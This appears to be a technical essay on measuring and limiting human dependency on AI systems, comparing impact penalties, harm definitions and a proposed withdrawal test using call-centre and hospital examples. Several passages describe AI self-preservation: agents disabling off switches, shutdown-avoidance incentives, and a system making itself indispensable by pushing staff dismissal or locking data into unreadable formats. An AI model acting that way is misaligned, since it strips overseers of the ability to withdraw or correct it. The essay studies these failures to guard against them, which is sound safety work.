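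In the call centre, each rollout simulates a withdrawal. In month 12, the verifier models switching off the system and calculates that the centre would handle 40 calls an hour instead of 120, which is what a manager would need to know. It then runs the second rollout, in which the system stopped one month earlier and the centre handles 44. The verifier reports only the difference between the two rollouts, which is again 4, so its result leaves out 76 of the 80 calls an hour that the centre would lose.

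Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a car on a winding road to describe a similar fault. If the agent driving the car does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. The agent therefore gets no penalty if it spills the coffee while driving. Likewise, once the staff can't answer any calls without the system, the system could delete their old manuals without any extra penalty, because the calls would go unanswered in both rollouts.

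They suggest a better version of doing nothing, such as following the road, but warn that it is hard to define one for every task. For the call centre, that version might be running the old software, and someone would have to check that it still works.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and explains that it allows for other processes, including people, that keep adjusting to what the agent does. This is reasonable if people adjust in ways that suit them. In the call centre, however, people adjust by losing skill, and each month's loss becomes part of the baseline.

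### Measuring what is out of reach

The call-centre example uses calls as the measure of loss, but a general method can't assume that someone has picked the right quantity. Krakovna and colleagues instead ask which states of the world have become harder to reach.

They first define the reachability of a state *x* from a state *s*:

*R*(*s*; *x*) = max E[γ^*N*].

*N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *s* to *x*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting to *x*. A smaller γ gives lower scores to states that take longer to reach.

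Relative reachability then measures how much reachability the agent has destroyed, averaged over all the states in the set *S*:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

For each state *x*, the formula counts the drop in reachability compared with the baseline and ignores gains. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the rest.

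In the call centre, suppose *S* contains ten levels of unaided service, from 10 calls an hour to 100 in steps of 10. Assume for now that the staff can't regain lost skill. With initial inaction, they could reach eight of the levels, up to 80. After a year with the system they can reach four, so *d* is 4/10, or 0.4. With the starting-state baseline, *d* is 0.6.

If the staff could relearn everything in two years, the penalty would depend on the discount factor γ. With γ at 1, every level is still reachable eventually, so the penalty is zero. With γ at 0.99 a month, a level that takes 24 months to regain has a reachability of 0.79, so there is some penalty. Discounting is a crude way to account for recovery time, and a specification could limit recovery time directly.

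A larger problem is that reachability depends on what the agent can do. The call-centre system can reach 120 calls an hour whether its human colleagues are experts or beginners. To detect a dependency, the verifier has to calculate what the staff could reach with the system off, as the ten-level example does. Alexander Turner, who developed a related penalty, acknowledged a similar limitation in an online discussion in 2020. He wrote that if the agent breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, the loss may never show up in its own options. A loss of staff skill may not show up there either if the system never relies on that skill.

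### Sushi, vases and boxes

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each one was designed to expose a particular fault.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal, which it can do without touching the dish. But eating is irreversible, so an agent with the starting-state baseline is penalised when the customer eats. It therefore takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference. The call-centre system could similarly delay retirements, since the starting-state penalty includes the 12 calls that retirements remove.

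In the Vase world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The initial inaction baseline is the world without the agent, where the vase breaks, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from it. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Similarly, a call-centre system penalised for every difference from the world without it might earn a reward for clearing a backlog of complaints and then let the backlog build up again.

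In the Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can push it either to the side or, on a shorter route, into a corner from which it can never retrieve it. A fourth world gives the agent the chance to disable its own off switch. The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting:

| World | Fault | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
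| Sushi | Takes the customer's dish | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Off switch | Disables the switch | Passes | Fails | Not tested |

The test conditions were favourable because the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and the researchers picked the β that worked best for each penalty in each world. An AI system in a real call centre would have neither advantage. The tests are therefore better evidence that some penalties have faults than that the penalties that passed would work in practice.

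### Effects that the task requires

Stepwise inaction avoids both interference and offsetting, but these worlds didn't include a task that requires an action with a delayed side effect. Krakovna described this gap in the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, published under her username, Vika (2020).

In one of her examples, an agent has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving unless the agent stops it. The rollout at the moment of acceleration shows that the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more, so the agent receives the penalty then, and the penalty is the same whether or not it stops later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to stop, and stopping may itself be penalized.

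A call centre could have the same problem if installing the system meant converting customer records to a format that staff can't read without it. With a stepwise baseline, the system would be penalised only on the day of the conversion. From the next day, the unreadable records would be part of the baseline, so making a readable copy would not reduce its penalty. With an initial inaction baseline, the penalty would continue until the system made a readable copy.

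Making that copy and stopping at the red light are both forms of offsetting, so whether offsetting is good depends on what the agent undoes. Restoring the staff's skill would be good, but putting the vase back on the belt is bad. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting.

Vika prefers to keep initial inaction as the baseline and correct the reward. If the agent earns a reward at every step while the vase is intact, instead of one reward for picking it up, it no longer gains by putting the vase back. Similarly, the call centre could reward its system for keeping the backlog short.

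Her alternative for tasks with rare rewards is to restart the initial-inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. This wouldn't suit a call centre that rewards its system for every call, because the baseline would restart so often that it would behave like the stepwise baseline, and the year's loss of 48 would disappear again.

### When switching off looks like the harmful act

In the discussion under Vika's post, another reader asked why the agent couldn't compare the results of its options with the current state. Turner replied that he liked this baseline but that it leads to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". The agent is currently running and could stay running, so letting someone shut it down would be a large change and incur a large penalty.

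In the call centre, this incentive grows with the dependency. On the first day, switching the system off would reduce service from 120 calls to 100, a penalty of 20. After twelve months, the penalty would be 80. Keeping the system on would incur no penalty, because callers would get the same service as before. A verifier with this baseline would approve running the system for another month and reject a plan to retire it.

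The verifier correctly estimates that callers would lose 80 calls an hour if the system stopped, but it wrongly attributes all of that loss to the shutdown and none to the preceding year. By month 12, even a careful shutdown can't avoid a loss that the centre could have prevented in month 2.

The off-switch world shows that other baselines can also give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. If the agent does nothing in this world, someone turns it off before it reaches its goal. Disabling the switch leaves it with more options than it would have had by doing nothing, and a penalty on lost options alone does not count that gain. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not.

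Counting gains in staff skill would be a mistake, though. A system that trained staff to handle 110 calls an hour, compared with 88 without it, would incur the same penalty as one that let them slip to 66. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can get in the way of desirable change. A verifier could avoid the conflict by separately measuring and limiting increases in the system's own power and decreases in what people can do without it.

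### Replies and later proposals

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Their method rewards the agent for being able to complete a hypothetical new task, chosen at random, that begins where the current one ends.

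On its own, this reward encourages the agent to interfere, because taking the customer's sushi keeps more future tasks possible. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets full credit for a future task if it could complete that task at least as quickly as the reference agent could. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events.

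The method worked perfectly in the simplest gridworlds. In larger ones, the researchers had to approximate it with a neural network, and it became less reliable. In the largest puzzle, agents with the extra reward caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for agents without it. In the Sushi world, adding the reference agent reduced interference from 0.64 incidents per run to 0.05.

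The paper recommends initial inaction over stepwise inaction because of delayed effects, which supports the baseline that gave 48 in the call centre. But the future tasks it considers are still tasks for the agent. To detect a dependency, a verifier would have to include tasks for people working without the agent, such as answering 80 calls an hour for a day with the system off.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a penalty from a slightly different situation. An agent doesn't yet know its true goal, but a person will reveal it later. Its best policy is to balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of goals later. If the person has a probability *p* of revealing the goal at each step, the weight of the penalty should be *p*/(1 − *p*). (The paper says that this weight grows without limit as *p*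 approaches zero, but the formula gives the opposite.)

A designer might use the same formula for dependency, with *p* as the chance of withdrawal. If that chance were 0.5% a month, the weight would be only about 0.005. The penalty could still matter because it covers the whole discounted future, but it would shrink as withdrawal became less likely. Grid operators avoid this by assuming that the component has already failed.

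Another commenter on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong, argued that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent may have an incentive to restrict its own future choices. In his example, a robot receives a reward at a blue button and a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so taking it incurs a large penalty. If the robot can first block itself from turning towards the red button, it incurs one smaller penalty and can then take the direct route. This works because the penalty measures what the robot could do, even though it was never going to press the red button.

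A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the problem to the penalty's dependence on the best the agent could do, not to how the stepwise baseline resets. It calls a penalty without that dependence "kinda" time-consistent. A penalty based on the number of calls staff can handle unaided doesn't depend on the system's own options, so the system would gain nothing from this trick.

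Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, are sceptical of all these methods. They argue that none can guarantee safety when an agent first acts in the real world, that all assume the agent can observe everything relevant, and that none distinguishes good large changes from bad ones. They did no experiments, but their objection to long simulations is convincing because errors accumulate with each simulated step, and future-task penalties have to simulate a world without the agent from the start.

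Initial inaction has the same weakness in the call centre. The figure of 88 relies on an estimate that, without the system, retirements would have reduced unaided capacity by 1 call a month. If they would have reduced it by 2, capacity would have fallen to 76 anyway, and the loss due to the system would be 36 instead of 48. Records from a similar centre that never bought the system would help check the estimate. Without them, a cautious verifier could use the starting-state figure of 60, which needs no such estimate but may attribute some of the loss from retirements to the system.

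More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addressed the lack of guarantees by adjusting the weight of the penalty as results come in. Its guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes hold with a finite amount of data. This could work well for errors that appear while the system is running, but it would be much less useful for lost skill if outcomes were recorded only from a system that had never stopped.

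### The level from which harm counts

A penalty gives the size of a change, but a safety specification also has to decide whether the change is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a causal definition of harm in an appendix to their paper on guaranteed safe AI. It gives every outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and adds a default utility, which represents what is expected or normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it meets two conditions:

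1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. A different event would have led to a better outcome.

In the call centre, let utility be the number of calls handled per hour. If the system stops on its first day, the centre handles 100 calls but would have handled 120 had the system kept running, so the second condition holds. The withdrawal does no harm if the default is the level before adoption (100), because the centre is back where it was, but it is harmful if the default is the level after adoption (120).

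The lower default therefore distinguishes losing a benefit from having a dependency, at least on the first day. After twelve months, because of retirements, staff would handle 88 calls unaided even if the system had caused no loss of skill. Under a default of 100, the withdrawal would still count as harmful, although the centre would be no worse off than if it had never used the system.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses this kind of definition to measure the amount of harm. It subtracts the actual utility from either the default utility or the utility of the alternative, whichever is lower. In its example, the customary tip is 20%, but Alice could give at most 5%. If she gives 1%, the harm to the waiter is 4 percentage points, not 19.

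Applied to a system that stops after twelve months and leaves the staff with 40 calls, the formula gives:

| Default utility | Harm from stopping the system | Harm from having adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 120, the service since adoption | 80 | 48 |
| 100, unaided capacity before adoption | 60 | 48 |
| 88, unaided capacity now if the centre had never adopted it | 48 | 48 |
| 40, unaided capacity now | 0 | 0 |

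The amounts in the middle column vary with the default because the alternative to stopping the system was to keep handling 120 calls, and the default is never higher than that. The alternative to adopting the system was never having it, which would have left 88, so the amount is 48 for any default of at least 88. A verifier that assesses the decision to adopt the system is therefore much less sensitive to the default than one that assesses the decision to stop it.

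The bottom row is a danger for both. If "normal" means what similar call centres can do unaided, and those centres have all used the system for a year, the default may have fallen to 40 as everyone's skill declined. Under the definition, there is then no harm, even though the staff have lost more than half of their capacity.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which gives a closely related definition, says that the default utility generally depends on context and assumes that whoever builds the model will supply it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) does not need a default utility because it compares an action with a default action. If the default action is never to adopt the system, the harm of adoption in the call centre is 48. But someone still has to choose the default action, and a designer who chose "keep the system running" would bring back the shutdown problem.

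The verifier won't find any harm from adoption under either approach by looking only at service while the system works, because the centre handles 120 calls an hour and no alternative in the example does better. To detect it, the verifier has to apply the definition to a simulated withdrawal or count unaided capacity as an outcome in its own right.

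## A withdrawal test that a verifier could run

A verifier can simulate the withdrawal of an AI system long before anyone withdraws it. It could do this for every state that a proposed plan might lead to, and approve the plan only if people could cope in all of them. A plan would pass this withdrawal test if, at every state it may reach,

- removing the system would cost at most *L*, and
- service would return to an acceptable level within a time *T*.

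Whoever writes the safety specification has to choose *L*, *T* and the acceptable level. That level should be no higher than people could have reached without ever using the system. Otherwise the test would reject a system that gives people a new benefit, even though withdrawing the system would take away only that benefit.

Grid operators already simulate losses in this way under the N-1 rule. Impact penalties also use simulations in which the agent stops acting, but they subtract one simulation from another, so most of the loss can cancel out. The withdrawal test instead compares the result with a fixed level. It combines older ideas from ecology, control engineering and computer science, but the test itself is new and nobody has yet tried it on a real system.

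### Twenty weeks of full delegation

Imagine that a hospital's doctors read 100 emergency head scans a week and get 90 of them right, which gives them a skill of 0.9. An AI system then takes over all the reading. The doctors' skill decays by 2% a week, the rate that Park and colleagues derived from the Polish colonoscopy study. If the system disappears, the doctors go back to reading every scan, and their skill *H* regrows each week at the speed

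d*H*/d*t* = 0.05*H*(1 − *H*).

The evidence for the 2% is weak, and the 0.05 is simply an assumption.

The hospital considers 85 correct readings a week acceptable and wants to be back at that level within *T* = 26 weeks of a withdrawal. Until then, it counts each week's shortfall from 85 as a loss, and it tolerates a total loss of *L* = 300 readings.

After *t* weeks of full delegation, the doctors' skill is 0.9e^(−0.02*t*). Getting from a skill of *H* back to 0.85 takes

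20 × [ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(*H*/(1 − *H*))] weeks.

| Weeks of full delegation | Skill at withdrawal | Weeks to recover | Correct readings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.71 | 17 | 111 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 22 | 196 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 26.3 | 291 |
| 52 | 0.32 | 50 | 1,217 |
| 104 | 0.11 | 76 | 2,905 |

The hospital crosses the limit when skill falls to 0.61, shortly before week 20. Patients notice nothing that week, because the AI system is still reading every scan.

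A verifier that checked only the present state would discover the problem only after the hospital had crossed the limit. Suppose instead it checks a plan for the next four weeks. In week 15, it approves full delegation, because the plan ends in week 19 with a recovery time of just over 25 weeks. In week 16, the plan would end in week 20 with a recovery time of 26.3 weeks, so the verifier rejects it.

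Skill is still 0.65 at that point, and the hospital could keep the system by having doctors read 51% of the scans without AI. According to Park and colleagues' equation for skill, the doctors' skill would then stay just above the limit indefinitely.

The decay rate could easily be wrong. If skill decayed by 1% a week, the hospital would cross the limit in week 39, and at 4% it would cross in week 10. Until the hospital has measured the rate, a cautious verifier has to assume it will cross in week 10, so with four-week plans the verifier would reject full delegation in week 6.

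### States from which recovery is still possible

Mathematicians have studied limits like the hospital's 0.61 for decades. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it is still undamaged but will hit the wall. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, separates such states from those in which it is still possible to keep within the constraints. The second set is called the viability kernel.

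Martin (2004) applied the theory to lakes in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*. Phosphorus from farms can turn a clear lake cloudy, but farmers need fertiliser to stay profitable. The lake can look healthy for years while phosphorus builds up, and then change suddenly. In one type of lake, even stopping all farm pollution would not clear the water, because the sediment keeps releasing phosphorus.

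Martin also modelled a sudden disturbance as a jump from one state to another. There may be many ways to restore the lake from the new state, and she used the one with the lowest cost, which could be money or the time that people have to put up with turbid water. If nobody can restore the lake before a deadline, the cost is infinite. When several jumps are possible, she used the one with the highest restoration cost.

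The withdrawal test follows the same pattern, with the withdrawal as the jump, *T* as the deadline and *L* as a limit on the cost. Like Martin's lake after the disturbance, the hospital is in a poor state in the first weeks after a withdrawal but may still recover.

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) lists three remedies for a state outside the viability kernel: relax the constraints, allow more effective measures, or change how the system behaves. A hospital that had already delegated for a year could accept a recovery time of 50 weeks, hire outside radiologists, or find a faster way to train its doctors. But these remedies may be expensive or unavailable, so the verifier shouldn't count on them unless the hospital has arranged them in advance.

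Martin's approach needs an addition when nobody knows exactly how the system will respond. De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, calls a state resilient if some strategy can bring the system back to normal under every disturbance in a chosen set. The strategy can adapt to what has happened so far but can't rely on knowing the future. One possible measure of resilience is the worst-case recovery time under the best strategy.

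De Lara also gives a probabilistic version, in which the strategy only has to succeed with, say, 95% probability. This would be easier for the hospital to pass, but someone would have to estimate how likely a decay rate of 4% is. Where people disagree about the probabilities, De Lara suggests using the worst of their estimates. That would suit guaranteed safe AI, since its world models can contain a set of probability distributions. He acknowledges that such general definitions are hard to compute with.

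### A short plan that ends somewhere safe

Careful drivers in fog go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. They don't know what lies further along the road, but they can drive safely for hours if they keep checking that they could still stop.

Engineers use the same idea in predictive control, where the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. A short plan could look safe but leave the machine unable to avoid a crash just after the plan ends. The controller therefore accepts a plan only if it ends in a terminal safe set, the states from which the machine has a known way to stay safe for as long as necessary.

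In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) used this idea to build a safety filter for machines controlled by AI. The AI proposes an action, and the filter searches for a backup plan that starts with this action and ends in the terminal safe set. If the filter finds one, the machine carries out the action. If not, the filter looks for the smallest change to the action that would make a backup plan possible. If that fails too, the machine follows the rest of the last backup plan into the safe set.

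The machine can therefore stay safe even though each plan is short. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that if the controller can always remain within the terminal set, a valid plan now ensures another at the next step. It also warns that a filter's guarantee is only as good as its model and its safe set, and that a valid set is hard to construct for a changing environment.

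Some engineers drop the terminal set because of this difficulty. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that checks safety only up to a finite horizon. The paper argues that a robot generally can't prove it will be safe for all time without strong assumptions about surroundings it hasn't seen. The filter runs within milliseconds. But like the hospital's thirty-day guarantees, it has a weakness, which is that satisfying its condition now doesn't ensure that the robot can satisfy it later.

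For the hospital, the terminal safe set contains every state with a skill of at least 0.61. From any of these states, the hospital can either maintain that skill with enough practice or remove the AI system and recover within 26 weeks. If the verifier later refuses to renew its approval, the hospital can shut the system down, so its managers are under less pressure to renew on weak evidence. But "safe" has a weaker meaning here than for Wabersich and Zeilinger's machines, because the hospital may give substandard service for up to half a year.

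The hospital must also be in the safe set throughout the plan, not only at the end, because the supplier might withdraw the system in the second week.

### Thirty weeks instead of four years

Because the plan lasts four weeks and recovery can take up to 26, the verifier's world model has to be accurate for the next 30 weeks. It doesn't have to predict when the supplier will withdraw the system or what the hospital will look like in four years.

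If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula guarantees safety with a probability of 81% over 30 weeks and 23% over four years. The hospital would probably want better than 81%, and could get it by making the model a little more accurate, but a four-year guarantee would require a far more accurate one.

At some point, the verifier may reject every plan that includes the AI system. The test ensures only that the hospital can still manage without the system when that happens, provided that the model was right. It doesn't guarantee that the hospital will be safe for four years. The hospital also has to measure its doctors' skill before each renewal. If the verifier instead started from the skill it predicted last time, errors would build up from one renewal to the next, and the hospital would lose most of the advantage of short plans.

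### The condition in temporal logic

To check the condition automatically, a verifier needs it in a formal language. Temporal logic can express statements about when something is true, such as "always" or "within 26 weeks". In this notation, the withdrawal test is

AG[0, *N*] [remove] ⟨staff⟩ (*loss* ≤ *L* ∧ F[0, *T*] G[0, *M*) *ok*).

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG[0, *N*] | Whatever happens under the plan, at every moment until it ends at time *N*: |
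| [remove] | if the system disappeared at that moment, |
| ⟨staff⟩ | the staff would have a way to respond that ensures, whatever else happens, |
| *loss* ≤ *L* | a total loss of at most *L*, |
| ∧ F[0, *T*] | and that at some moment within *T* |
| G[0, *M*) *ok* | service becomes acceptable and stays so for at least a time *M*. |

The last part comes from research on machines that may break a rule briefly. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to leave its lane because another vehicle crowds it. Requiring the car to stay in its lane at all times would be too strict, but requiring only that it eventually return would be too lenient, since it could drift out again a second later. The paper therefore requires the car to return by a deadline and then stay in its lane for a minimum time.

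Their own formula is slightly stricter, because it considers only the first recovery. If the hospital reached 85 correct readings in week 10, fell below 85 in week 12 and recovered for good in week 20, it would fail under their formula. The withdrawal test can allow such a relapse, because *L* already limits the harm it does.

Chen and colleagues also measure the margin by which a system passes. A hospital that would recover in 17 weeks has nine weeks to spare, and one that would recover in 22 has four. Reporting this margin at every renewal would let managers see it shrinking long before the verifier rejected a plan.

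The part of the formula about the staff matters because a recovery that needs luck shouldn't count. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (Özkan and Würdemann, 2021) studies a simpler condition: whenever a system reaches a bad state, it must be possible to reach a safe one within *k* steps. The bad states can include any that result directly from outside interference, such as a withdrawal. But a system could meet this condition even if only one fortunate sequence of events leads to safety. The withdrawal test instead requires a response that works in every case, as De Lara does.

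Özkan and Würdemann show how to check their condition by working backwards from the safe states. An algorithm finds all the states that can reach safety in one step, then in two, and so on until it finds no new ones. For the hospital, doctors with a skill of 0.844 need one week to reach 0.85, and those with a skill of 0.607 need 26 weeks. The verifier could do this calculation once, then compare each plan with the result.

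The method is guaranteed to finish only for systems with a particular structure, in which a larger state can do everything that a smaller one can. The hospital example has this structure because more skill never makes recovery slower, so the verifier only has to check the lowest skill level that the plan could lead to. A realistic model of a hospital might not have this structure.

*Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) defines recovery differently. A system has recovered when everything it might do from then on is something it could also have done if the fault had never occurred. Under this definition, the hospital would have to return to a skill of 0.9, the level it would have had if it had never used AI. Even after only 12 weeks of delegation, this would take slightly more than 26 weeks, so the hospital would fail the test.

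A specification could also set a level that service must never fall below. *Time-Bounded Resilience* (2024) describes systems that can recover within a given time without entering an unsafe condition. A limit on the total loss doesn't rule out one disastrous week, so a hospital would probably want a minimum as well.

### A model without the right variables

A verifier can only simulate what its world model contains. If the model includes patients, scans and the AI system but no doctors, nobody reads scans after a simulated withdrawal, so the plan fails the test and the people who built the model have to find out why. A specification that counts only missed bleeds would not reveal that doctors are missing from the model.

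A model that includes the doctors but gives them a constant skill of 0.9 would be more dangerous, because every simulated withdrawal would succeed, even after ten years. The test doesn't protect against this error, and could make it worse by giving managers confidence in a recovery that can't happen.

A specification could therefore let a simulated recovery use only resources that someone has recently tested, whether doctors or old software. The hospital could also stop using the AI system for a day and compare the results with the model's prediction. But nobody can demand evidence for a resource they don't know they need, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

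### Recovery rates that nobody has measured

The hospital can measure how fast skill decays while the AI system is running. It's harder to measure how fast skill comes back, because doctors regain it only after they stop using the system. Park and colleagues leave randomised trials that measure learning and forgetting rates to future work.

The result depends heavily on this number:

| Regrowth rate per week | Last week of full delegation before crossing a limit | Limit reached first |
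|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 9 | Recovery time |
| 0.05 | 19 | Recovery time |
| 0.1 | 31 | Loss |

If skill also decayed by 4% a week instead of 2%, a regrowth rate of 0.025 would mean crossing the limit before week 5.

The hospital could run a small experiment in which a few doctors, after 12 weeks of delegation, go back to reading every scan unaided for eight weeks. If the regrowth rate were 0.05, their skill would rise from 0.71 to 0.78. If it were half that, their skill would reach only 0.75. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 1,070 test readings, which several doctors could share. The result would apply only to a moderate loss of skill. Doctors whose skill had fallen to 0.2 might recover much more slowly or much faster than the equation predicts.

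This uncertainty is a reason to start cautiously, but the test is still worth running. A hospital that knows neither rate could start by delegating half of its scans and increase this share as its measurements improve. It would learn about recovery while it still had enough skilled doctors to manage without the system.

### Small losses from many systems

If the hospital used 20 AI tools for different tasks, and losing any one of them meant 50 fewer correct readings, each tool would be within a limit of 300. But if all 20 came from one supplier, the hospital could lose them all at once, which would mean at least 1,000 fewer correct readings. The loss might be larger, because doctors relearning 20 tasks at the same time will learn each one more slowly.

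The verifier must therefore also simulate the loss of groups of tools that share a supplier, a cloud service or an underlying model. It can't test every combination, since 20 tools can form more than a million groups.

The withdrawal test is better than a penalty on each system's own contribution at catching gradual losses that several systems cause together. Each contribution might be acceptable under such a penalty, but the test applies to the combined result. Once the doctors' skill has fallen to 0.61, the verifier rejects any plan that would reduce it further, however little each system contributes.

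This could be unfair to the last system added, which may have caused almost none of the decline. The hospital could avoid this by giving each system a share of the permitted loss in advance. But the verifier would then need to track how much of that loss the other systems had already used.

### Who acts after the withdrawal

Martin assumes that an institution manages the lake, can choose any permitted measure, and has the money to pay for it. She then takes the best result it could achieve. If a verifier did the same for the hospital, it would assume that the doctors start practising immediately and that nothing gets in their way.

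Real recoveries are slower. Suppose it takes six weeks to find someone who can check the doctors' readings, and the doctors learn nothing in the meantime. They then have 20 weeks left to recover, and the last safe moment to withdraw the system moves from week 20 to week 14. If the doctors can spend only half their time on scans and relearn at half the speed, recovery after 12 weeks of delegation takes 34 weeks instead of 17.

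Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter works out a definite list of backup actions before the machine moves. The hospital should likewise write a recovery plan that specifies who will read scans, who will check them and who will pay. The verifier can then simulate that plan instead of the best one imaginable. The simulation must exclude everything that would disappear with the AI system, such as the supplier's training courses or an AI tutor that runs on the same model.

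The simulation should normally have the system stop without warning, as it might if the supplier went bankrupt. But the hospital shouldn't plan to switch the system off at once whenever there is a problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that no single response is always safe, since a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may do harm if it stops immediately. It recommends a transition that suits the task. If the hospital controls the timing, it can phase the system out, starting with the scans its doctors read best.

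### Leaving out the probability of withdrawal

Insurers usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. If a withdrawal would result in 111 fewer correct readings and has a 5% chance of happening this year, the expected loss is 5.6 correct readings. Setting a limit on this expected loss may seem natural for the verifier.

However, an AI system can affect the probability of its own withdrawal. After 12 weeks, the hospital's managers might still be willing to remove the system if a better one came along. After two years, they would hardly consider it, because a withdrawal would cause the loss of 2,905 correct readings. If their reluctance lowers the chance of withdrawal to 0.1% a year, the expected loss nearly halves, to 2.9 readings, even though the loss from a withdrawal is now 26 times as large.

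An AI system that aimed for a good score would therefore have a reason to make itself harder to remove. It could encourage the hospital to dismiss its last radiologist, or store scans in a format that no other system can read. Even without such behaviour, a verifier that used expected loss would become more lenient as the hospital became more dependent.

Carey and Everitt (2023) describe this loophole in *Human Control*, which sets three requirements for an AI system that accepts shutdown. Two of these are that the system must shut down when a person tells it to, and that it must ensure the person gives the order whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. These two aren't enough, because an agent could meet both and still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable". If stopping it would do great harm, even an attentive person has no reason to give the order.

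Their third condition is that people can always shut the system down without being worse off than a neutral level. To check it, they calculate what would happen if someone imposed a shutdown, regardless of how likely that is. This is the closest published idea to the withdrawal test.

Carey and Everitt's condition averages over possible outcomes, while the withdrawal test limits the loss in the worst case. Their condition also lets benefits offset losses, so if the calculation includes four years of excellent service, the hospital could show a net benefit even if the withdrawal was a disaster. The withdrawal test counts only what happens after the system is gone, and adds a deadline for recovery.

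Other definitions of safe shutdown don't deal with indispensability directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an agent to shut down on request and not to try to prevent such requests. The hospital's AI system could meet both requirements and do its job well while the doctors forgot how to read scans. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that its definition could cover harmful shutdowns if a state counted as safe only when the agent could shut down there without doing harm. The withdrawal test is meant to determine which states those are.

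Carey and Everitt also discuss an earlier method, causal indifference, that keeps probability out of an agent's decisions. The agent evaluates its actions as if someone outside had fixed the instruction it will receive. It then gains nothing by making a shutdown order less likely, but still has a reason to prepare for one. A verifier that simulates a withdrawal without considering its probability gives the hospital's system the same incentives.

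### Is the test too strict?

A critic could reply that ignoring probability leads to absurd results. The hospital couldn't manage without electricity for 26 weeks, but nobody thinks it should therefore stop using electricity. People sensibly depend on many things that hardly ever fail.

Passing the test can also mean fewer correct readings while the system is still working. Suppose the AI system reads 95% of scans correctly. To stay above the limit, the doctors would have to read 51 of the 100 weekly scans themselves from week 16 onwards, and they would misread more of them than the system would. By the end of the second year, patients would have received about 1,400 fewer correct readings. But if the system disappeared at that point, the hospital would avoid losing about 2,650 correct readings. On these numbers alone, the practice is worthwhile only if a withdrawal is more likely than not.

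The hospital can avoid most of this harm by having doctors read the scans before the AI system checks them. Patients would still benefit from the system's accuracy, and the main drawback would be the extra time doctors spend. The doctors might take less care if they know the system will catch their mistakes, so the hospital would still have to test them without it.

The test can also take probability into account without creating the wrong incentive. Just as grid operators use probability only to choose which losses to test, a regulator could exempt electricity, or allow a larger *L* and a longer *T* for services that very rarely fail. The regulator should decide this before the hospital adopts the system, using facts that the system can't influence, such as how often similar suppliers have gone bankrupt. It shouldn't loosen the limits if withdrawal is unlikely only because the hospital can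 no longer manage without the system.

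## How the cases compare, and which dependencies are worth accepting

A withdrawal test is worth having only if it would catch real dependencies in time and pass most useful systems. Nobody has run one on these cases yet, so the table contains assessments made in hindsight. Its last column gives the result a verifier would probably have reached with the data available before the trouble started.

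| Case | What was being lost | Measured beforehand? | Trigger | Substitutes | Recovery time | Would the test have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio grid, 2003 | Margin to survive losing a line | Data existed, but nobody was using it | Lines touching trees | Cutting demand | Up to four days | Yes |
| Spanish and Portuguese grids, 2025 | Ability to hold voltage down | Yes, but the model assumed that generators followed the rules | Generators disconnecting | More voltage-controlling units | About a day | No, the grid had passed |
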